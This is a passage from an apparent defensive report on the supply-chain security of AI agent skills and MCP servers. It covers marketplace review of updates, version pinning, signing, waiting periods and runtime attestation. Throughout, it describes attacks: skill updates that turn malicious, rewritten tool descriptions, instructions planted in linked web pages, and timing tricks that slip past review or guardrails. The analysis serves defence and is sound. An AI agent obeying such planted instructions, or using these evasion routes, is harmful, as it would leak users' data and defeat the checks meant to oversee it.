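The Hacker News (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenClaw also announced daily re-scans of all active skills to find any that had become malicious. OpenClaw's later description of its audits doesn't mention the daily scans. Because a published version on ClawHub can't change, a daily scan examines the same files every time. It can still catch malware that antivirus companies have only just learned to recognise, or a web address that has since gained a bad reputation. It would probably miss a rewritten page at an address that still has a good reputation. A publisher who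 thinks ClawHub wrongly flagged a skill can ask for another scan.

On skills.sh, the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk supply the audits, and Vercel's installation tool shows the results before it adds a skill. Vercel says the review of a new or changed skill starts only after an installation is reported, which means at least one user would install a bad update before anyone reviewed it. That conflicts with Snyk's statement that its analysis finishes before a new skill reaches the user's machine.

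The Paperclip copies suggest a rule like this isn't enough. People kept installing them for three weeks after they turned malicious. If the rule was already in force, either the new review didn't happen or it found too little for Vercel to remove the skills.

Anthropic has the strictest published rules for updates, but they cover only its directory of plugins, which are packages that can contain skills. The directory follows a branch of the publisher's GitHub repository and scans each new version. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes. For some plugins, the reviewer handles only the first version, and later ones go live automatically if they pass the scan. Users keep getting the last published version while a new one waits.

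Anthropic treats remote MCP servers, which it lists as connectors, very differently. It scans a connector when the developer submits it. After that, developers can add or change tools without resubmitting, and as of July 2026 there was "no scheduled re-review", according to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*. Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy, so it may still check particular servers when it has a reason to, but a change to a tool doesn't require it to do so.

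OpenAI requires every skill in a plugin to pass safety and security scans, which it says can take up to two hours, before the publisher can submit the plugin. For MCP tools, OpenAI appears to keep a reviewed copy of the tool list. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, someone signing as Mark G. wrote that changes to tool names, descriptions or input formats need a new version, scan and review. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation. The arrangement it describes would stop rug pulls that rewrite a tool's description, but not those that change only the server's code.

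According to Anthropic, the open MCP Registry makes publishers prove that they own their web domain, but Anthropic's own directory doesn't. Proof of ownership makes it harder to impersonate a company, but it doesn't show what the company's server does.

| Marketplace | What starts a new review | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A new release; also daily re-scans, as announced in February 2026 | Web pages and packages outside the folder |
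| skills.sh | An installation, if the folder has changed | The folder, until someone installs the new copy; outside pages and packages |
| Anthropic, plugins | A new version in the publisher's repository | Outside pages and packages |
| Anthropic, connectors | Nothing scheduled as of July 2026 | Tool descriptions and server code |
| OpenAI, MCP tools | A change to the tool list, names, descriptions or input formats | Server code |
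| MCP Registry | Unclear; listing requires proof of domain ownership | Server code |

The table omits SkillsMP because Cao and colleagues found that it publishes no evaluation results for its skills. Companies that don't want to rely on a marketplace can scan skills themselves. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation check skills and plugins when its members upload them to Claude.

### Cost

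Xiong and Zhang point out that if a registry grows while its review budget stays the same, each listing gets less attention. ClawHub's listings nearly doubled in three months, and few registries could double their staff that quickly. Vercel has another reason to object to reviewing every update, because skills.sh charges nothing and keeps no copies of the skills it lists.

ClawHub and Anthropic already check updates automatically, so such checks are evidently practical. Human reviewers' time is more limited, but a marketplace can direct it to the skills where an attack would do the most harm. In June 2026, the most popular 1% of ClawHub's listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads, and the top 10% accounted for 47%. Having people read every update to those 650 skills would be manageable, and it would protect the skills with enough users to make it worthwhile for an attacker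 to wait.

An attacker could respond by releasing a harmful update just before a skill becomes popular enough for human review, but the update would then reach fewer people. The marketplace would also have to keep reviewing a skill after it crossed the threshold. Otherwise a publisher could wait for the extra scan to finish before making a harmful change, as on the platform Orca Security tested.

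### Delay

Reviewing updates also slows down honest publishers. A two-hour scan is a minor nuisance, but a human review that takes more than a week would often be out of date before it ended, because the author would have changed the skill again. Anthropic's appeal process has this problem. An appeal against a refused version lapses if the publisher releases another version.

Review does the most harm when it delays a security fix. Suppose someone finds a dangerous flaw in the PDF library that extract.py uses, and the skill's author releases a corrected version the same day. If the check flags that release, every user keeps the flawed version until a reviewer is free. Under Anthropic's rules, a failed security scan also holds up later versions until a reviewer clears the plugin, so the author can't avoid the wait by submitting another version.

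Marketplaces can limit the harm from review delays by moving declared security fixes to the front of the queue. Attackers would then label their updates as security fixes, but this would only get them a faster human review. The marketplace could also warn users about the flaw while they wait. Delay also has some value, since it gives outsiders time to notice a bad release. It seems reasonable to let small updates through after an automatic check, and to require human review when an update adds a download, a new web address or access to credentials. Most honest edits add none of these, but this rule would still miss a harmful sentence that uses access the skill already has.

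### False assurance

A badge can do harm if users trust it too much. Someone who sees "Pass" may skip reading SKILL.md, even though the scan behind the badge may miss most of what a person would notice. Some ratings also barely distinguish between skills. Cao and colleagues found that the marketplace SkillNet rated 82% of its software-engineering skills "Good" for safety, 18% "Average", and none "Poor", the lowest rating.

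Reviewing every update could make the problem worse, since users might take "we check every version" to mean that every version is safe. Browser stores reviewed updates too and still gave badges to some of ShadyPanda's extensions.

The checks are still worth keeping, because even a weak scanner blocks some known malware. Xiong and Zhang recommend describing them more precisely. A listing could show which version the marketplace examined, when, and whether it checked the metadata, ran an automatic scan or had a person read the skill. Koc and colleagues also want users to see the evidence behind a verdict.

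None of these studies tested whether such labels change what users do, and many people will probably look only at the badge's colour. But a company's security team could act on the labels, for instance by accepting only versions that a person has read. The label "version 1.4, read by a reviewer on 3 March" is useful to that team only if it can ensure its agents are running version 1.4.

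## Pinning, signing and delaying updates

A security team that has approved version 1.4 of a skill can compare hashes to check that an agent has the same files. Pinning keeps the installer on that version until someone decides to replace it. Signatures and waiting periods can give that person some evidence about a new version.

### Hashes, lockfiles and signatures

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, a common choice. Changing one letter of SKILL.md produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different folder match a given hash.

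A publisher who plans a swap has an easier task, because they can write both the harmless and the harmful folder and adjust each until the hashes match. This takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts for an *n*-bit hash, or 2^128 for SHA-256, which is infeasible. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, still mostly uses the older SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. GitHub rejects files made by that method, so its commit hashes still work as pins, but SHA-256 is safer.

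A lockfile lists what a user or team has installed. Astro's *lockfile* describes one for a skill installer called rosie. Each line gives a skill's name, source, branch or tag, exact commit and installation date, and marks the skill "pin" or "auto". A team can keep this file with its code so that everyone installs the same versions.

A useful lockfile entry includes both a hash and a way to retrieve the approved version. In April 2026, the documentation for Skills CLI, the skills.sh installer, showed project lockfiles with a source and a hash but no commit. Someone with that lockfile could tell that the repository had changed, but would have to search its history for the approved version.

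To sign a release, the publisher's computer hashes the folder and combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but that person could have stolen the key, or could be the author and mean harm.

Provenance is a separate claim about where a file came from, and it can be correct even when the file wasn't built from the public source code. The Paperclip attacker's second Python package had harmless-looking source code in a public repository. Zenity Labs found that the repository's automated workflow downloaded a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand, and published that to PyPI. The workflow proved its identity to PyPI through OIDC, a login protocol that needs no stored password, so PyPI could correctly record which workflow had published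 the package. Anyone who read the source code, however, would have read a different program from the one published. To rule this out, someone has to rebuild the package from its source and compare the result with the published file.

### An update, step by step

Suppose a user has pinned pdf-processing since May, and its author releases a new version in September. A careful installer would handle the update like this:

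1. It downloads the new version into a temporary folder that the agent doesn't read.
2. It sorts the files by path and computes a hash over their paths and contents. Including the paths means that renaming a file also changes the hash.
3. It compares the result with the lockfile and stops if they match.
4. If they differ, it shows the user which lines the author added or removed.
5. It asks whether to accept the new version.
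6. If the user accepts, it moves the folder it has just compared into place and records the new hash. It must not download the files again, because the server could send something else the second time.

Existing installers do parts of this. GitHub documents *gh skill update* as listing the skills that have updates and asking for confirmation, but doesn't mention showing the changed lines. A small installer called ski compares the old and new versions before it applies an update.

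GitHub's command stores the recorded hash in SKILL.md and compares it with the repository, which reveals changes by the publisher. But if a program on the user's machine edited the skill and left the stored hash alone, the comparison would still match. The ClawHub installer hashes the local files themselves, according to skills.sh's *ClawHub CLI*, so it can detect such edits.

Showing the changes helps only if someone reads them. At the median pace Wang and colleagues measured on GitHub, a user with 20 skills would have about seven sets of changes to read every day.

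### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 1.3 of pdf-processing has a dangerous flaw that version 1.4 fixes. The author signed both, so both signatures stay valid. An attacker who controls the download server can keep sending version 1.3, and a user who checks only the signature will accept it.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design first published in 2010, prevents this with several small signed files. One lists the hash of every current release, and a second gives the current version number of that list. A third, the timestamp, identifies the newest version of the second file and expires after a short time, perhaps a day. A root file lists the keys that may sign each of the others.

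The user's installer stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower, which blocks a return to the old list. If the attacker instead keeps sending the same files, the timestamp expires and the installer raises an error. A new user's installer has no stored number, so the expiry date is their main protection. TUF also lets a marketplace keep the key that signs releases offline and require several people to sign, so breaking into the download server isn't enough to approve a new release.

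TUF doesn't stop a malicious publisher from releasing a harmful update. It would still improve on comparing hashes alone, because a different hash doesn't show which version is newer. According to its documentation, Skills CLI treats any difference between the stored and current hashes as an available update. If someone moved a repository back to a flawed commit, Skills CLI would apparently offer the old files as an update.

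### Public logs of releases

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces long-lived keys with ones that last minutes. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account, and the publisher signs the release with the key. The signature then goes into a public log, where anyone can add entries but nobody should be able to remove them.

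The log combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one hash covers every entry. To check that a release is in a log of a billion entries, a user needs about 30 other hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final hash, which outside monitors can compare with earlier copies.

If an installer accepts only logged releases, an attacker can't secretly give one victim a special version. A thief who publishes from the author's account also leaves an entry that the author can notice, but only if the author checks the log. Harmful releases can be logged too, so someone like the Paperclip attacker could log every release truthfully under their own account.

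### Pinning an MCP server's tools

Users can pin a tool description in much the same way. When the user approves a tool, their program saves a hash of its name, description and input format, then recomputes the hash before each call. If the hash has changed, the program stops and asks the user whether to continue.

The 2025 proposal *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface) adds signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The provider signs a definition that includes the tool's permissions, and any change requires a new signed version and the user's approval again. If the definition changes but its version number doesn't, the program logs possible tampering and asks the user to reapprove the tool. The definition can also include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the responses it returns.

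ETDI handles old versions less strictly than TUF. In ETDI's sample procedure, an older version triggers a warning, and each program's policy determines whether to allow it. If the policy allows it, the procedure saves the older version as the approved one in place of the newer one.

A larger gap is that the provider writes the definition. ETDI requires a new version when a tool's function changes, but a dishonest provider can change the server's code without changing the signed definition or the API contract in it.

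Adoption of ETDI has been limited. SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* reports that developers explored it in a proposed change to the official Python toolkit for MCP, but that support is not yet universal. SecureW2 sells the certificate services that ETDI would need, so it has no reason to understate adoption. SecureW2 also reports that some gateways, which sit between agents and MCP servers, already check tool lists against saved copies. Unlike ETDI, this simple pinning needs no cooperation from the provider.

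According to the proposal, repeated approval requests could also burden users. People who must approve every spelling correction will probably stop reading the prompts.

### What installers do by default

Most skill installers let users choose a version, but don't pin one unless asked. The skill commands GitHub introduced in April let users pin a skill to a tag, which is a named version, or to a commit (GitHub, 2026). Without pinning, the install command takes the latest tagged release, or the newest commit on the main branch if there is no release (GitHub, *gh skill install*).

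Pinning to a tag is weaker than pinning to a commit hash because a repository's owner can normally move the tag to different files. GitHub offers publishers immutable releases, which even administrators can't alter, and says users who pin to one are fully protected if someone takes over the repository. That protection covers the released files, but not the web pages an agent reads when following instructions in those files.

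OpenClaw's *Skills* lists an optional version number for installing from ClawHub. In Claude Code, Anthropic turns automatic updates on for most of its official plugin marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones.

| Installer | Version installed by default | Updates by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's skill commands | Latest tagged release, or newest commit | When the user runs a command |
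| skills.sh installer | Whatever the repository holds at the time | When the user runs a command |
| OpenClaw, from ClawHub | Apparently the latest release | When the user runs a command |
| Claude Code, most official marketplaces | Version the marketplace lists | Automatic |
| Claude Code, community and third-party marketplaces | Version the marketplace lists | When the user asks for one |

Pinning is useful even for skills that update only by hand, because the user may run a command that updates everything. GitHub's command skips pinned skills, so a user who wants a new version of an invoice skill won't also update a pinned pdf-processing skill by accident.

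Some pins are controlled by the plugin author or the marketplace rather than the user. According to Anthropic, if an author sets a version number in a plugin's settings, Claude Code keeps that version until the author changes the number. This prevents unfinished work from reaching users, but a malicious author can change the number. In July 2026, an Anthropic page also described the company's community marketplace as pinning each plugin to one commit, but by November the page no longer mentioned this.

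A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management* confirmed that Cursor's interface didn't show a plugin's installed version or whether an update was available. Users could find the commit hash in a folder name on their disk.

### Would a pin have stopped the known attacks?

A user who pinned a clean copy of the Paperclip skills before 11 July 2026 would have avoided the malicious setup guide, because the installer would have skipped the later update.

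However, the copied Paperclip program in the same repository had become malicious before the skills did, so a commit from 8 July contained clean skills and a malicious program. Pinning that commit protected someone who used only the skill folder, but not someone who also ran the program. A commit hash covers the whole repository, so a reviewer who reads one folder has checked only part of what is pinned.

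Most users probably installed the skills after 11 July, and pinning them then would have kept the malicious guide in place. Pinning would have worked better against postmark-mcp, because anyone who had pinned an earlier version would never have run the one that copied emails.

Pinning would not have stopped AIR's experiment, which changed a linked web page, not the skill's files. If the author of pdf-processing moved the list of invoice layouts from the website into the skill's folder, the hash would cover the list, but the list would go out of date unless the author kept releasing new versions. The agent program could instead save a hash of the page and stop when the page changes, but it would also stop after every honest correction.

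Packages are easier to pin. Li and colleagues argue that pinned dependencies and lockfiles would prevent the attack SafeDep described, with almost no effort from the skill's author. The first pin takes little effort, but the author then has to release a new version of the skill whenever the PDF library's maintainers fix a flaw.

### Waiting before accepting a new version

Another approach is to accept a new version only after it has been public for several days. If researchers find malware in that time, the user never installs it. The idea began as protection against broken software. The update tool Renovate added a delay in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it.

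Security became the main reason for delaying updates in 2025 and 2026, when npm, uv and several other package tools added waiting periods. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined the waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 adopted the delay in its first ten months. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose reasons the researchers could establish. Among settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days. One project misspelled the setting and so had no delay.

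The study measured adoption, but the Paperclip attacker's campaign gives some evidence on whether waiting works. Researchers caught both malicious Python packages within two hours, so a one-day wait would have been long enough to avoid them. But a user with a seven-day wait would have accepted the changed skills on 18 July, two weeks before anyone found them. In the event-stream case, 24 days passed between the malicious release and the first report of an odd warning.

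News that a package is malicious also has to reach the user's installer. Downloads of the first Python package continued for 13 days after researchers identified it, though some of these may have come from automated copying or research. An installer should therefore check the package against a list of known malicious packages when the waiting period ends.

For skills in Git repositories, the installer needs to count the delay from the date a marketplace or log first recorded the files. An attacker can backdate a commit, because its date comes from the author's computer. The delay also has to cover first installations, since most people who installed the Paperclip copies were probably new users.

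#### Delayed security fixes

Delaying updates also delays fixes. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that links outdated dependencies to higher security risk. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are malicious and how often they fix vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

Let *m* be the share of updates that are malicious, and *F*(*w*) the fraction of those that someone catches within *w* days. Let *s* be the share of updates that fix a security flaw, and *r* the daily chance that an attacker uses such a flaw against the user. If a malicious update and an exploited flaw do equal harm, waiting *w* days pays when

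*m* × *F*(*w*) > *s* × *r* × *w*

Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious, researchers catch 80% of these within a week, and one update in 50 fixes a flaw. A seven-day wait is then worthwhile if *r* is below about one in 1,750. These numbers are invented, but the risk from delaying fixes rises with every extra day, while most of the benefit of waiting may come in the first day or two if researchers work as fast as they did on PyPI.

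Exempting security fixes from the delay removes most of its downside, provided that someone other than the publisher has confirmed the flaw. GitHub lists a quick response to critical patches among the intended benefits of Dependabot's delay.

#### If everyone waits

Delaying an update protects users only if someone examines the new version during the delay. On PyPI, researchers and automated scanners examine new packages, so finding a malicious one doesn't have to depend on ordinary users installing it first and being harmed.

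On skills.sh, by contrast, an installation triggers the review, so if every user waited seven days, the review would start seven days late. A waiting period couldn't do much good there unless Vercel scanned changes as they appeared. An attacker can also delay the attack until the eighth day, so the review has to involve more than watching whether early users are harmed.

### Internal marketplaces

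Few individuals will read changes, keep lockfiles and follow security warnings for every skill they use. An organisation can do this once for all its staff by running its own marketplace. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends this rather than relying on scanners, along with pinning versions and controlling who can add or update a skill. Trail of Bits publishes its own curated collection of skills, but its advice also applies to collections run by others.

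Anthropic supports such marketplaces in Claude Code. A company can keep the list of plugins in a private repository, pin a plugin to an exact commit, and require the marketplace on every employee's machine. Organisation owners can also distribute plugins through marketplaces in Claude itself, according to Anthropic.

A company that wants to use pdf-processing could copy one version into its own repository. A reviewer would read the files, replace the link to the author's website with a local copy of the invoice layouts, and specify an exact version and hash for the PDF library. When the author released an update, the reviewer would look at the changed lines, wait a few days unless it included an urgent fix, and then update the pinned version for everyone. The company still wouldn't control the remote text-recognition server, so the reviewer might replace it with a program that runs locally.

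This takes staff time, and the company's copy will fall behind if nobody is responsible for it. Employees may then install the public version themselves. The private marketplace also becomes a valuable target, since whoever can change it can reach every employee. Cursor's team marketplaces can pick up changes automatically, checking as often as every ten minutes, so a bad change could spread before anyone noticed. Requiring a second person to approve each change would make that harder.

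## Runtime attestation: what it could prove about a skill

A company can approve version 1.4 of the pdf-processing skill and pin it on every laptop without knowing which version a particular laptop is running. The pin is a setting on the laptop, so an employee or a malicious program could change it. With runtime attestation, the laptop would send the company signed evidence of the software it is running, and the company would check it before giving the agent any invoices.

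### How attestation works

The usual terms for attestation come from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An attester is a machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved programs. A relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do, such as whether to release a file. The document is informational and sets out roles and requirements, but it doesn't define a protocol for exchanging evidence.

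Evidence starts with measurement, which means hashing software before it runs. In a typical chain, code in the computer's read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application. Altered software can't hide the change because the layer beneath has already recorded its hash. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to trust its manufacturer.

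The machine signs the evidence with a key that ordinary software can't read. Some processors can also run a whole program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that even the operating system can't read or modify code there, and that the hardware signs a hash of the exact program image it loaded. The signature traces back to the company behind the hardware platform.

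A laptop could still record good evidence in May and send it again in September. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, which the laptop has to sign along with the measurements. *PRA-TLS* (2026) used the proof tool Tamarin to check such a protocol for evidence about a client application, and found that it never accepts replayed evidence. But a nonce only shortens the gap between check and use. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have taken its measurements long before it signed them, and that its software can change immediately afterwards.

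### A skill call with attestation

Suppose the company's agents run on protected hardware and its invoices are on a separate server. In this hypothetical arrangement, opening an invoice in September would work like this:

1. The agent asks the invoice server for a file, and the company's verifier replies with a nonce, *n*.
2. The hardware retrieves *m*, the hash of the agent program that it recorded at startup.
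3. The agent program hashes the pdf-processing folder as it loads it (*s*), the text-recognition server's tool descriptions (*t*) and the permission settings (*p*). It also notes the name and version of the model (*v*).
4. The agent program computes one hash over all of these, *d* = H(*n*, *s*, *t*, *p*, *v*), and the hardware signs *m* and *d* together.
5. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes *d* from the separate values, and looks for each value in its list of approved ones.
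6. If everything matches, the verifier issues a result that is valid for five minutes, and the invoice server releases the file.

The hardware attests only to *m*. The other values come from the agent program, so they are only as reliable as that program. The skill must also stay the same after step 5. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a suitable rule, under which the agent program treats every skill as unverified unless the operator approved it at startup, and lets no skill change during a session.

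If the author adds a line to extract.py, *s* changes and the verifier refuses, even if someone has edited the laptop's lockfile to match the new script. This is the clearest advantage of attestation over a pin that only the laptop checks.

If someone adds an instruction to the web page of invoice layouts, all the values stay the same and the server releases the invoice. The agent program could hash the page when it reads it and report the hash, but the verifier would need an approved hash to compare it with.

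If the operator of the text-recognition server starts keeping copies of invoices, the evidence doesn't change either, because the server's code runs on someone else's machine. The operator would have to supply separate evidence about that machine. A rewritten tool description, however, would change *t*.

A company that runs its own model can detect a change by hashing the model's files. With a hosted model, *v* is only the name the agent program requested, and the provider may change what runs under that name. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a method for proving that a specific model produced a specific output. It could help if providers adopted it.

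The evidence would reliably reveal three of the seven ways a skill's behaviour can change: a published update, a rewritten tool description and a new agent program. It would reveal a new release of the PDF library only if the agent program also measured the packages that the script downloads. If a date trigger was written into extract.py in May, the script would still pass in September because the file would be unchanged.

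### Recording the code that ran

The agent program has to hash the code it loads, because the code on disk may be different. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real OpenClaw security update. The old version of a packaging skill included version-control files, which can contain private data, in the packages it published. The new version left them out. In the test, the agent selected the new version, but the agent program still held a reference to the old code in memory and ran that code instead. The agent published the right document along with the files that the update should have excluded. The records listed the new version as both active and selected.

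This kind of mismatch contributed to many of the failures in the benchmark. The researchers ran 14 models on tasks in which a skill's code, permissions, workflow or version had changed. An attack succeeded in 139 of 840 runs. In 78 of those, it first succeeded after a call ran code other than the version the agent had selected. A log of selected versions would have listed the wrong code in all 78.

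Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better records help with repairs. Two small Qwen models each had to diagnose 77 faulty setups and choose a repair. A new session then attempted a task. The table shows how many of the 154 attempts ended with useful work and no harm.

| Method | Successes, of 154 |
|---|---|
| Model with ordinary logs, file hashes and approval records | 76 |
| The same, plus records of the code each call ran | 101 |
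| Fixed rule that compares hashes and saved references, with no model | 100 |
| Restore all approved code and restart | 107 |

The extra records made a large difference, but a simple rule used them almost as well as a model did. The hashes of the executed code contributed the most. Without them, the models succeeded 85 times instead of 101.

Hashes can also miss faults, because even a perfect record can't reveal a fault in code that somebody has approved. A simpler rule that checked only hashes took no action in 46 of the 154 attempts. These were probably the 23 setups, each tried with two models, in which the agent ran an approved but faulty older version or used the wrong copy of correct code.

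The benchmark's own test software produced its records, without hardware signatures. They are a reason to record what each call runs, but they don't show that the record must be signed. A signature matters when someone might falsify the record or when its reader doesn't control the machine.

### Identity and good behaviour

Attestation's main limit is that it proves "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts it. A matching hash is evidence of good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it. Even that isn't enough for a skill because, as Badhe and Tiwari note, signatures and provenance can show that a package is intact but not how a model will interpret its text.

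Runtime attestation can prove that a safety check ran, but not that the check worked. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves to users that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe content. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so the other 46% could have carried a valid proof. A malicious developer could also practise getting past the guardrail, because its code has to be public for users to verify it. The researchers warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

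Monitoring tracks what an agent does rather than which software it runs. Attestation could show that the approved version of pdf-processing was running at 10:04, while a monitor could show that the agent sent an invoice to an unfamiliar address at 10:05. That can be called a violation only if someone has already decided where the agent may send invoices.

The phrase "behavioural attestation" blurs this distinction. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that is essentially signed monitoring. Software on each machine watches which files an agent opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes. Once a second, it sends a signed record to a verifier, which checks it against the rules for the agent's task.

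AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, after about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough to include a password. It raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, though these contained only 42 actions. One attack used a compromised tool, the closest match to a malicious skill. In a separate test, AEGIS missed that attack unless it also searched for known patterns of malicious instructions. The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS depends on the quality of its rules. It also needs control of the whole cluster, which someone running an agent on a laptop doesn't have.

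### What developers have built for agents and MCP servers

Jin and colleagues' system is one of the few with measured overhead for a common agent. They ran OpenClaw in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The hardware hashes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs that hash together with a hash of the request and response. The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change.

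The measurement doesn't cover the private agent, and it wouldn't cover any skill loaded with it, so the proof would look equally valid before and after a malicious update. The wrapper could hash the skill as well, but an agent that can run commands inside the protected area might still tamper with the guardrail or bypass it. The researchers suggest loading only text into that area. That would rule out scripts such as extract.py, which would have to run in a separate area that can't change the program measuring them.

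*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what skills need. Its system, Omega, measures the agent's code, the model, any add-ons to the model and the policy that governs the agent, then combines them into one signed identity. It could presumably treat a skill folder as another component. Starting a separate protected virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents inside one machine and isolates them from each other. It also reuses measurements of unchanged parts. Omega assumes that a component will behave as measured once it has been validated, but a skill with a dormant trigger would break that assumption.

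For MCP servers, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no special hardware. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity, its version and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The agent program checks the statement before using the server and allows only tools on a fixed list. In tests, the program rejected all 27,025 distinct unlisted tool names and all 14,378 forged statements that a language model generated.

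The statement contains no hash of the server's code or tool descriptions, so an approved server could change either one and still pass the check, which the program repeats before each call. Metere acknowledges that the check doesn't detect later changes and leaves them to a separate monitor. The list would still block a newly added tool. Public MCP servers published no such statements when Metere wrote, so the program's developers approved Google's Gmail server through their own signed connector.

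| System | What the signature covers | Measured results | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | Guardrail code, request and response | Responses and checks 25–38% slower; about 0.1 seconds to create a proof | The developer's agent and its skills; the hosted model |
| Omega | Agent code, model, add-ons and policy | Speed similar to unprotected systems | Code running on outside services |
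| Attested tool-server admission | Server's identity, version and clearance | All forged statements rejected | Server's code and tool descriptions |
| AEGIS | Agent's recorded actions | Under 0.055% of processor time for checking; file operations up to 28% slower in a worst-case test | Anything the rules don't mention |

None of these systems attests skills from a public marketplace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists signed evidence of agents' actions as an open problem. It calls adapting protected hardware to language models a significant engineering challenge, partly because the models need so much memory. Omega's results suggest that a well-equipped cloud provider can do this, but that is little help to someone running an agent on a laptop.

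### Obstacles to attesting skills

#### The user's own machine

A skill often runs with the same access as the user, so it may be able to alter the agent program that measures it. Birkholz and colleagues require the measuring software to be isolated from what it measures. In many cases, the machine's owner must also be unable to extract the signing key, since anyone who has it can forge evidence. A phone maker can arrange this more easily than the developer of an agent that people install on all kinds of computers.

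The evidence is also weaker when an attacker has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses physical attacks on protected hardware by supplementing the manufacturer's endorsement with one from the organisation that runs the machine. A company can then accept evidence only from machines it has endorsed, and can revoke an endorsement later. This suits a data centre better than a marketplace that doesn't know its users.

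#### Remote servers and fetched text

Server operators choose whether to provide evidence, and dishonest ones have little reason to. Honest operators may lack the hardware or want to keep their code private. An agent program could reject servers that provide no evidence, but that would currently exclude most of the useful ones.

Text that the agent fetches during a task is harder to handle, because it may be text that nobody has seen before. A company could approve a fixed copy of the invoice layouts, but it can't approve in advance every email, search result or supplier's invoice that an agent will read, and any of these may contain instructions. Evidence about the agent program remains just as valid after the agent reads a malicious email.

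#### Who supplies the reference values

If the publisher supplies the approved hashes, a malicious publisher will approve its own malicious update. If the marketplace supplies them, attestation shows that the skill in use is the version the marketplace approved, but anything its reviewers missed will still pass. A company can keep its own list of approved hashes, but then it has to review the skills itself.

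The list also gives little information about combinations. Suppose a company accepts two versions of each of ten skills, three releases of the agent program and two models. The verifier needs only 25 reference values, but an agent with all ten skills could run in 2¹⁰ × 3 × 2 = 6,144 different configurations. Nobody will have tested them all, even though a skill's behaviour depends on the program and model it runs with.

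#### Privacy and lock-in

Evidence can reveal which skills a person uses, such as one for managing an illness or looking for a new job. It can also show an attacker which outdated versions to exploit. In one arrangement Birkholz and colleagues describe, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and forwards only the verifier's result to the relying party. The invoice server would then receive confirmation that the agent had passed, but not a list of its skills. The verifier would still receive all the evidence, so it matters who runs it.

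Attestation can also shut out legitimate software. A user who changes one line of OpenClaw's code gets a program with a different hash. If large services accepted only a few companies' agent programs, that user would lose access even if the change made the program safer. Metere argues for a shared evidence format so that servers don't need a separate document for each vendor. This would help smaller developers, but services could still reject their programs' hashes.

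### Attestation or tighter permissions?

The best reason to require attestation is that a pin helps only someone who controls the machine. A bank deciding whether to give data to a customer's agent can't inspect the customer's lockfile, and an employer with 10,000 laptops can't assume that every one still follows the company's settings. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model or operating in a tampered environment, so checking its login isn't enough.

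Signed records of the code each agent ran would also help after an attack like the Paperclip campaign, where install counters couldn't show which machines had run the malware. Companies that kept these records could find the affected machines instead of treating every installation as suspect.

Attestation and pinning depend on the same hashes and usually the same review. Neither would detect the rewritten page of invoice layouts, but permissions could limit the damage. An agent that can send data only to the company's own servers can't send an invoice to a stranger, whatever instructions the page contains. This holds whether the bad instruction came from an update, a web page or a new model. Permissions also need no special hardware. In Jin and colleagues' test, the protected server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month if running continuously, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about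 $8 a month, for an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that supports the simpler approach. SkillFortify creates a lockfile and checks each skill's hash at installation. It also estimates what access a skill needs from signs such as web addresses and shell commands. It assigns each of eight resources, including files, the network and the clipboard, an access level of none, read, write or admin. If the estimated level for any resource is higher than the level the skill declares, SkillFortify reports a violation.

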